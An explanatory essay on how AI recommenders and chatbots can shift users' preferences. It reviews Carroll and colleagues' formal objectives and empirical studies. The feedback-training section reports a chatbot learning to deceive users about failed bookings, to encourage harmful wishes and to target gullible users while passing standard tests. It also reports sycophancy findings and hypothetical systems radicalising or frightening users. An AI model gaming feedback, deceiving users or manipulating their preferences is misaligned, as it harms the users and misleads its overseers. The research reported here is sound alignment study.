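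$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If Bob's later evaluations never count, the system gains nothing from making them more favourable, but it can still have reason to change him. If Bob starts with his natural preferences, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he is a conspiracy theorist when the engineers meet him, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he later recovers by chance, the policy keeps showing them and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist.

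Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and it can happen in cases less dramatic than a conspiracy theory. In another of their examples, engineers fit a reward model to Charlie's current preferences and use it to train a therapy chatbot for him. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he was about to start questioning them. Engineers could refit the reward model every few months, but if the chatbot has already kept Charlie from changing, he will confirm the old ratings.

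Serving someone's initial preferences can also change what they want. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises reward according to his initial preferences will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his initial preferences.

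Everitt and colleagues had proposed something close to initial reward to remove incentives to tamper with feedback. It removes the direct kind, where the system gains reward because the person's evaluations have changed. Derek's change of mind is a side effect of giving him what he asked for, and the system gains nothing from it. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an influence incentive, because every policy that succeeds at the objective will change him.

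These matches between training methods and objectives are only approximate. They assume that someone's cognitive state can be inferred from the interaction, that people in the same state change in the same ways, and that the training data cover enough of these states. When these assumptions fail, the reward model blends ratings from people in many different states, much as Ben's 52% blended two kinds of answer. Maximising a fixed blend can still reward influence, but the kind of influence is harder to predict.

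### How small a gain is enough?

Bob's numbers are extreme, but influence can also be rewarded when the gains are smaller. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that for real-time reward, almost any lasting gain is enough if the horizon is long enough.

The theorem covers simple cases in which a person has only two cognitive states, natural ($\theta_N$) and influenced ($\theta_I$). She starts in $\theta_N$, with the world in state $s_0$. There are finitely many states, and every action has a deterministic result. The system can reach a point where one particular action moves her to $\theta_I$ and leaves the world in state $s'_I$. After that, she can't return to $\theta_N$.

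Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the very long run, starting from $s$ and $\theta$:

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{\text{RT}}(\text{first } h \text{ steps})$$

Let $\Pi_N$ be the set of policies that never influence her. The theorem says that if there is some policy $\pi$ and some $\epsilon > 0$ for which

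$$\bar r(\pi, s'_I, \theta_I) - \max_{\pi_N \in \Pi_N} \bar r(\pi_N, s_0, \theta_N) > \epsilon$$

then real-time reward gives an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. In words, if the system can eventually do better per step with the influenced person than it ever could with the natural one, then every best policy over a long enough horizon influences her.

The proof relies on the fact that influencing the person takes a fixed number of steps, so the lost reward is fixed while the gain keeps accumulating. Suppose a music service earns 10 points of reward a day from a listener. It could spend 50 days playing songs she doesn't care for, earning nothing, and this would permanently give her tastes that earn 10.5 points a day. The service would lose 500 points and then gain an extra half point a day, so it would recover the loss after another 1,000 days. If it adds up reward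 over three years, the best policy is to change her tastes, even though she ends up only 5% easier to please.

This resembles Albert and Hahnel's result that small distortions in an economy grow once people's tastes adapt to them. But the theorem doesn't imply that the influence is bad. Someone whose friend takes her to the opera, and who learns to love it after a few dull evenings, satisfies the same condition and may be glad of her friend's influence.

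### Would a shorter horizon help?

If long horizons make influence rewarding, a natural remedy is to shorten them. In the extreme case, a myopic system considers only the immediate response to its next action. This removes some incentives, because a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step, so a myopic one can't learn to do it on purpose. Other kinds of influence remain possible but stop being worthwhile. For example, a system that looks only one or two steps ahead gets more reward by leaving Bob alone.

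But short horizons also leave out the later harm from influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which people click on before they know what is behind it. In a version with made-up numbers, a trusting reader gives 2 points to an ordinary headline and 3 to a clickbait one. After falling for clickbait, she loses trust in the site and gives 1 point to anything it shows her.

A myopic system picks clickbait because it earns 3 immediately, while an ordinary headline earns 2. A system that plans three steps ahead saves the clickbait for the last step, because two ordinary headlines followed by clickbait would earn $2 + 2 + 3 = 7$, while starting with clickbait would earn only $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$. If it makes a new three-step plan after every headline, it keeps postponing the clickbait, and the reader gets ordinary news indefinitely.

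So a longer horizon can remove an incentive to influence people as well as create one. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The longer horizon works here only because the reader's disappointment eventually lowers the reward. If the reward model were fitted only once, to trusting readers, it would keep giving 3 points to every clickbait headline, and a longer horizon wouldn't help.

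There may also be no single horizon that works for everything on a platform. A horizon long enough to get rid of clickbait could reward the system for building compulsive habits. Even for one kind of influence, lengthening the horizon can create an incentive and then remove it. In an example from the paper's appendix, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing her earns −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. With a horizon of one step, the system can't change her. With two to five steps it can, but it earns more by leaving her alone. Influencing her earns more with 6 to 15 steps, but no longer does from 16 onwards.

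Engineers may not even know what horizon their system has. Suppose a video site recommends one video at a time, with no explicit planning, and goes through this cycle:

1. Engineers train a model to predict how long a user will keep watching in this session if the site shows her a particular video next.
2. The site shows her the video with the highest prediction.
3. Engineers use the resulting sessions to improve the predictions, and the site goes back to step 2.

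The site only ever chooses the video that looks best right now. But if a video puts people in a mood to keep watching, the sessions after it will be longer, the predictions for that video will rise, and the site will show it more often. Carroll and colleagues point out that each round of this cycle is a step of policy improvement, a standard way of finding the best long-horizon policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining reaches the same policy as explicit long-term planning would. In practice, the predictions are often poor, users change for other reasons, and sites filter and reorder recommendations afterwards, so nobody knows how close real systems come to that policy.

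Krueger and colleagues would call the site's incentive hidden at first and then revealed. An incentive is hidden when a program behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and an apparently harmless change to the training procedure can reveal it. They also tested a way to keep such incentives hidden, which worked in their simplest test environments but not very well in their content recommendation experiments.

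### Putting the person in the state

An engineer might object that none of this requires a new kind of model. Bob's cognitive state $\theta$ is part of the world, so we could include it in the state and write a single reward function $R(s, \theta, a)$ that gives −100 or 100 as appropriate. The result is an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward and a best policy in the usual sense.

Formally, this is correct. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any way of scoring a whole sequence of events, there is an ordinary MDP with the same best policies, though its states may have to record everything that has happened so far. But the engineer has to choose the scoring before building the MDP. If $R(s, \theta, a)$ is the score that Bob gives in his current cognitive state, the engineer has chosen real-time reward, and the best policy still turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If $R$ is anything else, the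 engineer has to say which version of Bob supplies the score, and why.

Real-time reward isn't a neutral default, either. It can recommend something that every version of a person opposes. In another example from the appendix, a man in his natural state gives 5 to each step in which the system does nothing and 0 to each step in which it influences him. In his influenced state he is more generous all round and gives 25 and 20. He always prefers that the system do nothing. Here are the totals over three steps:

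| Who scores the three steps | Do nothing each time | Influence him twice, then do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The man in his natural state | 15 | 5 |
| The man in his influenced state | 75 | 65 |
| The man as he is at each step | 15 | 45 |

He may be better off in the state where he rates everything higher, but his ratings alone can't show that, as with the streaming service's viewers. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect what all of a person's possible selves agree on.

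### Would an uncertain system behave better?

Another hope is that a system would behave well if it were unsure what people want. A system unsure of Bob's preferences has a reason to ask him, watch how he reacts and avoid drastic steps until it knows more.

Caution of this kind would probably prevent many mistakes, especially ones that are hard to undo. But in the examples above, the system already knows each of Bob's reward functions and exactly how each action would change him, and still no policy is best by all of them. An uncertain system would face the same problem once it had learned everything about Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from changing preferences themselves and not from a lack of information about them.

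Asking Bob is of limited help because his answer depends on when the system asks. He says no before the conspiracy theories and yes afterwards. Averaging the two answers is no better than pooling someone's spring and autumn choices, and a system with any control over when it asks or what it shows him first can affect the average. To behave better, the system would have to be uncertain about which of Bob's preferences should count, and more ratings from him can't settle that question.

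*Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the DR-MDP, likewise treats alignment as underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's evolving preferences should count. It therefore includes how people's evaluations develop in what designers should aim at. In the DR-MDP, Bob's reward functions score the system's actions, so he can give −100 to seeing conspiracy theories but has no direct way to object to becoming someone who enjoys them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions also score changes from one reward function to another, so that people could express meta-preferences explicitly.

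## What evidence is there that stated preferences move, and that AI systems move them?

Carroll and colleagues wrote their example so that Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist after a single step. Real people may be harder to change. The evidence is easy to misread because people often confuse the three claims it bears on: that answers vary, that preferences change, and that AI systems cause the change.

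Suppose a woman rates a chatbot's replies in March and again in June, and in June she prefers warmer ones. Her answers may have been inconsistent all along, so that asking her twice in March would have shown the same disagreement. She may have come to like warmth for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as loneliness. Or three months of using a warm chatbot may have changed her preference. A researcher can show that her answers vary by repeating a question. Showing that her preference has changed requires answers that drift over time rather than vary around the same point. Showing that the chatbot changed it requires comparing her with similar people who used a different chatbot or none, preferably assigned at random.

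### The same question, ten times

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Participants answered 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. The results come from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

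Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Someone who completed all five sessions answered each of these comparisons ten times. If she chose patient A eight times, her response stability for that comparison was 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

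A person with a fixed preference could produce all of this variation. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone whose reward for A always exceeds her reward for B by $\ln 4$ will still choose B in 20% of her answers. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just noise, because people were less consistent when they found a comparison difficult and when they seemed to weigh more of the facts. But the formula also predicts less consistent answers when two options are close, so this pattern doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

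To look for change, they fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and had the models predict her choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients. If two of her models agree on 90% of the pairs, and chance alone would make them agree on 50%, her model stability is

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.8$$

Sixty wavering answers are too few to estimate precisely how someone weighs eight facts, so models fitted to two sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person hadn't changed. But if the noise were constant, they would disagree as much when the sessions were two days apart as when they were two weeks apart. Agreement fell as the gap grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

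Keswani and colleagues then split the 404 participants at the median on both measures. Of these, 147 were relatively stable on both, 153 were relatively unstable on both, and 104 were stable on only one. For the people who were unstable on both, the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. Its errors rose significantly with time in three of the four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. The trend was smaller for everyone else.

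This is the study's best evidence of change, because if a person's preference were fixed and their noise constant, a model of them should predict their choices equally well next week and the week after. But people who became more careless over time would produce the same result. The study also reports that these participants shifted the importance they gave to different facts more and more as the sessions went on. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measure is a running total of squared changes between sessions, which can only rise and would do so even if the sessions differed only by noise.

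A real trend can be hard to interpret as well. The people who were stable on both measures came to rely more heavily on the facts they cared about most. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a hospital that wanted to follow their views should use their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case it should use the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and will have to ask people for their reasons. They also expect larger changes over periods longer than two weeks.

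No AI system was advising these participants, so any change in their preferences came from somewhere else, possibly from answering the questions.

### Can answering change what people want?

*Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences when asked about them. Which option they appear to prefer depends on whether they choose between the options, rate them or price them. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. These experiments show that how a question is asked affects the answer, but not that the effect lasts.

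The classic evidence for a longer-lasting effect comes from experiments in which people rate some objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The rating of the chosen object usually goes up and that of the rejected one goes down, as if choosing had changed what people liked.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in "How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences" (2010) that ratings of chosen and rejected items would move apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a man likes one poster at 7 and another at 5, but his ratings are slightly off each time, and he first gives both a 6. Asked to choose, he will usually take the one he likes better. When he rates them again, the ratings will on average be 7 and 5. The chosen poster is now rated 2 points above the rejected one, although he liked each exactly as much throughout, because his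 first ratings missed a preference that his choice revealed.

Experimenters can correct for this by having another group rate everything twice before choosing, since choosing can't have caused any gap in that group's ratings. When Enisman and colleagues (2021) pooled the studies that avoid the problem, they still found an effect. So choosing probably changes preferences somewhat, and *Constructive Alignment* adds that it does so most often when people's initial preferences were weak or uncertain. That may describe many raters choosing between two similar chatbot replies. But this kind of change pushes people further towards whatever they chose, which isn't necessarily what suits the company asking.

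### A chatbot and its simulated users

If people can be influenced, will training on their feedback find out how? The theory of influence incentives says only that some objectives would reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. They had the model talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process with the new version. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

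| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a user's wish to take drugs, steal or do something else harmful | Encourage the wish |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim that it had made the booking, or put the user off the trip |
| Action advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
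| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

The chatbot picked up these habits within a few rounds of training, even though they often went against its safety training.

Because testing a chatbot only on users who reward bad behaviour may be unfair, Williams and colleagues also ran versions of the therapy setting in which most users gave low ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and treat the others properly. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which in the main version suggested that gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't include these hints.

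Behaviour like this is hard to catch because most users never see it. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling.

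This experiment shows a chatbot gaming feedback, but not changing people's desires. In the therapy setting, the simulated user wants the drug from the start and gives a thumbs-up because the chatbot supports that wish. The action-advice setting comes closer to influence, since the user is undecided at first and the chatbot affects what he does and how he later rates it. But Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic, and they didn't test whether the 2% result carries over to it. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. With up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about slower kinds of influence.

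They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users would give this sort of feedback. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 suggests that some do. In its longer account of what went wrong, OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. Users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and launched it. Like the results with simulated users, this is evidence only about what wins approval.

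### What flattery does to an argument

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattery from AI affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a quarrel in which an online community had judged the narrator wrong. They read an AI reply that either sided with the narrator or agreed with the community, then answered questions as if they were the narrator. In another, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or was less inclined to.

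| Effect of the flattering AI, on a 7-point scale | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments with 2,405 participants in total and report that even a single interaction reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

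Because people were randomly assigned to an AI, the difference between the groups was caused by which AI they got. The two experiments don't show how far the flattering AI moved people from where they would have been without it. Everyone heard from some AI, and the less flattering one may have pushed people towards apologising as much as the other pushed them away. An inaction baseline would have required a group that thought the quarrel over alone. The researchers also measured people's judgements and intentions right after the conversation, and some people may have felt differently by the next morning. Still, the experiments directly show people giving better ratings to a system that had just changed their minds about something important to them.

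### Wanting more of it

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that asked people about their desire for the AI itself. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model in the same family, by adding a pattern to the numbers that pass through the network or subtracting it from them. The warmest version told jokes, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

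After the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. A company that collected ratings after single conversations would overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later.

Their attachment to the AI moved in the other direction. People with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, they rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek companionship from an AI in future, after adjusting for their initial answers. Among 1,506 other people who had only one session, a warm version had no detectable effect on this rating a month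 later.

This is probably the best evidence that an AI system can make people want more of what it provides. Like the viewers who came to prefer whatever the streaming service featured, these participants wanted more of what they had been given. Here, random assignment rules out the possibility that people who already wanted a companion had picked the warm version. But the effect on future plans was modest (the 95% interval runs from 3.2 to 8.5 points), and people may not act on their plans. Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Forty-four per cent did, but on average people with warm versions were no more likely to do so than people with cold ones.

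About 23% of people followed the worrying pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less, but 45% came to want it more and like it more. The warm versions produced roughly one additional case of the worrying pattern for every 23 people who used them. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations also mostly made no difference.

None of these measures recorded what people thought of their own wants, so they can't distinguish participants who, like Ana with her outrage feed, were glad to have those wants from participants who, like Ben, wished they didn't.

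The researchers also set the warmth themselves, so the trial doesn't show that training on feedback leads to warm chatbots. But they tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was closest to the moderately warm version, which had the largest effects on attachment and future plans. The warmest version put people off. The researchers suggest that training on ratings of single conversations may explain the trend, but many other things about these models changed over the same years.

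The study with simulated users shows that training can produce a system that games feedback, and the trial shows that a chatbot's manner can affect what real people want. Neither study tests the whole loop, in which people's feedback trains a system that then changes those same people.

### Thumbs-up in real conversations

Anthropic has data from closer to that loop. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone astray:

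- It could distort her beliefs, for example by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her.
- It could distort her value judgements, if she leaves it to the AI to decide whether she is a good person or whether her partner is a bad one.
- It could distort her actions, if she sends her boyfriend whatever the AI writes for her.

The most common kind of severe case, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

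These figures describe what a conversation could do to someone. Signs that it had actually happened were rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions and none for value judgements. But the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could find only signs that the user revealed before it ended. Someone whose values had shifted might not notice, and if she were happy with her new values, she would have no reason to complain. Finding no cases is therefore only weak evidence that no one's values shifted.

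Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But in this sample the researchers did find signs of people making judgements or taking actions against their own values, and those conversations got a lower share of thumbs-up than average. The signs often included regret, and some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI said afterwards that "it wasn't me", which is close to what Frankfurt's unwilling addict could say about taking the drug. So ratings sometimes reflect what people endorse, but mainly when people notice the problem and return to report it.

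The ratings may also be high because people asking for emotional support are more generous than people whose code doesn't work, though the pattern held when the researchers looked at each subject separately. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message.

A pattern in raw thumbs-up data also does not necessarily carry over into a trained chatbot. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, all designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement. Picking the highest-scoring replies did little to change how common this behaviour was. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but a reward model like this won't fix the problem either.

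### Experiments that found little change

Some of the largest experiments on recommendation systems found little or no effect on what people think. In "Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects", Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and recommendations. Across four experiments, they gave nearly 9,000 participants either balanced recommendations or ones slanted towards one side of a political issue. The slant was heavy-handed, but it had only limited effects on participants' policy views, and the researchers found no consistent sign that it polarised participants. They argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say that recommendation algorithms polarise people.

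Researchers working with Meta ran longer experiments on its platforms around the 2020 US election. In "How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?", Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different posts, but their political attitudes, feelings about the other party and political knowledge didn't change significantly. In "Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing", Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed about 23,000 users around a third less content from sources that shared their politics, and found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance to measure.

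These studies were large, used random assignment and changed what people saw on real or realistic platforms. They are strong evidence against the idea that a ranking algorithm can quickly give people new political opinions, but they are less informative about slow change. The Facebook users had been reading ranked feeds for years before the experiment, so switching them to another feed tested whether three months could undo any effect, not whether there had been one. Their friends were also still using the ordinary feed and could pass on what they saw there.

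Political views may also be particularly hard to move. By the autumn of an election year, most American adults have held theirs for a long time and hear about politics from many sources besides Facebook. Few people have equally settled views about AI companions, or about whether they were right in last week's argument. Choosing seems to change weak preferences more than strong ones, so recommendations and chatbots may too. There is some evidence of this for ordinary products. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) mentions an experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) in which the ratings shown for recommended items affected how much people liked them. But no study described here compared the same system's effects on weak and strong preferences.

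A few people's preferences could also change a lot even if the average change is close to zero. Suppose a feed moves 2% of its users by 20 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on anyone else. The average moves by 0.4 points. If people's answers typically differ from the average by about 25 points, a simple comparison of 10,000 people who used the feed with 10,000 who didn't would usually fail to detect that change. This isn't evidence that such a minority exists, but a researcher who suspects one would have to say in advance who is in it and study those people separately.

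## When preferences change, which of them should a system serve?

Even if researchers solved all these measurement problems, so that a system knew every preference a person has had or could come to have and how each of its actions would change them, its developers would still have to decide what it should aim at. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims under this assumption. Four of them count the person's evaluations at the start, at the end, at each moment, or only at the next moment, and each can reward influence that seems objectionable. The other four are designed to do more to avoid such influence.

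### Leaving the system's influence out

One natural idea is to ask what the person would have wanted if the system had never existed. The natural shifts objective scores each step with the preferences she would probably have had by then under the inaction baseline:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

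Suppose a therapy chatbot's user currently endorses an unhealthy pattern of thought. He scores each week in which the chatbot encourages the pattern at 10, but if he had begun to question it, he would score that week at −20. Either way, he scores doing nothing at 0. If $p$ is the chance that he would have begun questioning the pattern by a given week on his own, the expected value of encouraging it that week is $10(1-p) - 20p$, or $10 - 30p$. The chatbot therefore stops encouraging the pattern once $p$ exceeds one third. If it instead followed a reward model fitted to his preferences at the start, it would continue indefinitely.

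But the scores come from the preferences the user would have had without the chatbot, which he may never actually hold. If a conversation with the chatbot leads him to question the pattern in the first week, his new opinion counts for little until he would probably have reached it alone. And if his preferences would have become worse without the chatbot, it will gradually start to serve those worse preferences. As Carroll and colleagues point out, using this objective means giving up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have developed anyway.

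A stricter approach bans influence. The constrained objective lets the system serve the preferences a person has at each moment, but only with policies under which her cognitive states develop just as they would have without the system. Since these states include beliefs and emotions, this excludes much of what a good teacher or therapist does. It also forbids the system from preventing a change. If a teenager would have joined an extremist forum on his own, the system may not interest him in something else instead. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

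Developers could instead use a privileged objective, which scores everything by one chosen set of preferences, $\theta^*$, whatever the person wants at the time. These might be the preferences she would have if she were better informed, or the ones she had before anybody interfered. The objective may work well if the developers choose well, but its formula doesn't specify how to choose. Someone who privileges the original Bob's preferences but the energised Diana's must be using a criterion that the formula leaves out.

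### Serving a preference out of existence

Even a sensible choice of which preferences to serve can lead someone into a life he hates. Carroll and colleagues use the term "writer's curse" for the case of Derek, who wants to be a poet but hates the life once he has it. Without the assistant, he would go on wanting to be a poet and never become one. Privileging his ambition pushes him into poetry, as does serving his initial preferences. The natural shifts objective has the same result, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant.

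Judged by Derek's ambition to become a poet, the assistant has done everything right. But fulfilling the ambition also ends it. Once Derek is a poet, he isn't glad to be one, and the assistant is still counting the approval he would have given before he changed.

The case is adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit had most wanted to be a poet between the ages of 7 and 24, and then the desire faded, although he never decided that poetry mattered any less. In the adapted version, fulfilling the desire ends it. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018 manuscript, published 2019) describes an ordinary way for this to happen. Cheragh has had a novel in her head for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and then she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will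 wish she had.

### What every version of the person accepts

Carroll and colleagues' last proposal, ParetoUD, doesn't choose between versions of the person. It accepts a policy only if all of them rate it at least as highly as inaction. Write $V_\theta(\pi)$ for the total that policy $\pi$ can be expected to earn over all $H$ steps when a single reward function, $R_\theta$, scores every one of them. The policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

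$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Doing nothing always passes this test, so the system must also pick a policy that is Pareto efficient among the unambiguously desirable ones. This means that no other policy in that group is better according to some $\theta$ and at least as good according to all the rest.

Suppose an app can teach Nia the violin. She could remain a beginner who finds practice a chore, or become a keen player. Here is how each version of her would score a year of four possible programmes, with made-up numbers:

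| Programme | Nia as a beginner | Nia as a keen player |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0 | 0 |
| One lesson a week | 1 | 2 |
| Short daily lessons | 3 | 4 |
| Intensive drilling | −2 | 10 |

Drilling fails the first test because the beginner would rather have no lessons. One lesson a week passes the first test but fails the second, because both versions of Nia prefer short daily lessons. So of these four, ParetoUD selects short daily lessons. They will probably change what Nia wants, but ParetoUD allows influence that nobody objects to.

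ParetoUD also doesn't need the common scale that economists couldn't find. Each version of Nia compares programmes only with other programmes, so multiplying all the keen player's scores by 100 wouldn't change the answer. But ParetoUD sometimes gives no single answer. If the app can choose between drilling and daily lessons at random, any chance of drilling up to 60% passes both tests, since the beginner's expected score stays at or above zero. Within that range, a higher chance of drilling is better for the keen player but worse for the beginner, and ParetoUD doesn't determine which of them to favour.

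Doing nothing is the only policy that passes for Bob. The natural Bob gives it a total of 30 over three steps, and each conspiracy theory the system shows him lowers that total by 110. Any policy with even a small chance of showing him one therefore fails the first test. This seems right for Bob, but the same test also prevents the AI trainer from nudging Diana off the couch. The table compares the four objectives on all three people.

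| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Constrained | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Privileged, original preferences | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Privileged, altered preferences | Show conspiracy theories | Nudge | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

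Carroll and colleagues suggest that if ParetoUD leaves a system with nothing useful to do, developers should ask whether to build it. That advice is reasonable for a system that shows people conspiracy theories, but it's harder to accept for one that acts as a personal trainer.

The test also gives a veto to every version of the person that the system could bring about, including ones it never will. If some sequence of videos would turn a man into a fanatic who thinks cooking is decadent, that fanatic can veto a cooking lesson today. A more persuasive system can bring about more cognitive states in a person, so more versions of him can veto any given policy. This is odd, since the ability to brainwash people seems like a poor reason for a system to stop teaching them to cook.

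ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system can get him to drink two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. His original self scores this outcome 0, compared with −1 for drinking one unit. His frightened self also prefers two units to one, so ParetoUD allows the system to frighten him, even though his score for his situation at the time drops from −1 to −5. His anxiety doesn't affect the comparison because it lowers his frightened self's score for every policy, and neither self scores the change from one to the other.

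### What philosophers would tell Derek

Philosophers have mostly asked what a person should do for herself when her wants may change. Some of their answers resemble the objectives above, but philosophers defend them differently and disagree about Derek.

Parfit begins with desires that people no longer have. Some lapse by their own terms. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to only if he still feels like it then. Other desires don't depend on their own persistence. Parfit imagines working and paying for fifty years to save Venice, wanting it saved even if he stops caring, and then losing interest because of a new passion. If a desire's strength and duration count but its date doesn't, he should go on paying for the rest of his life, although he will never again want to. By the same reasoning, he would have a strong reason to write poems in middle age because he wanted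 to when he was young. Parfit thinks most people would find this hard to believe. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for ignoring such desires, but it does seem strange for an assistant to keep urging someone to write poems when he is content not to.

Future desires raise a different problem when they depend on values. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who prizes risk and spontaneity but expects to prize security and status in twenty years. Parfit calls it clearly irrational for him to give both sets of values equal weight, because he would be treating what he thinks worthless as equal to what he thinks worthwhile. The young man has to act on the values that now seem to him best justified. If he expected to grow wiser and knew what he would then believe, he would in effect believe it already. This argument is part of Parfit's case for the view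 that reasons depend on a person's present aims. According to *Parfit's P*, he ends up accepting a "critical" version of this view, in which some aims can be criticized.

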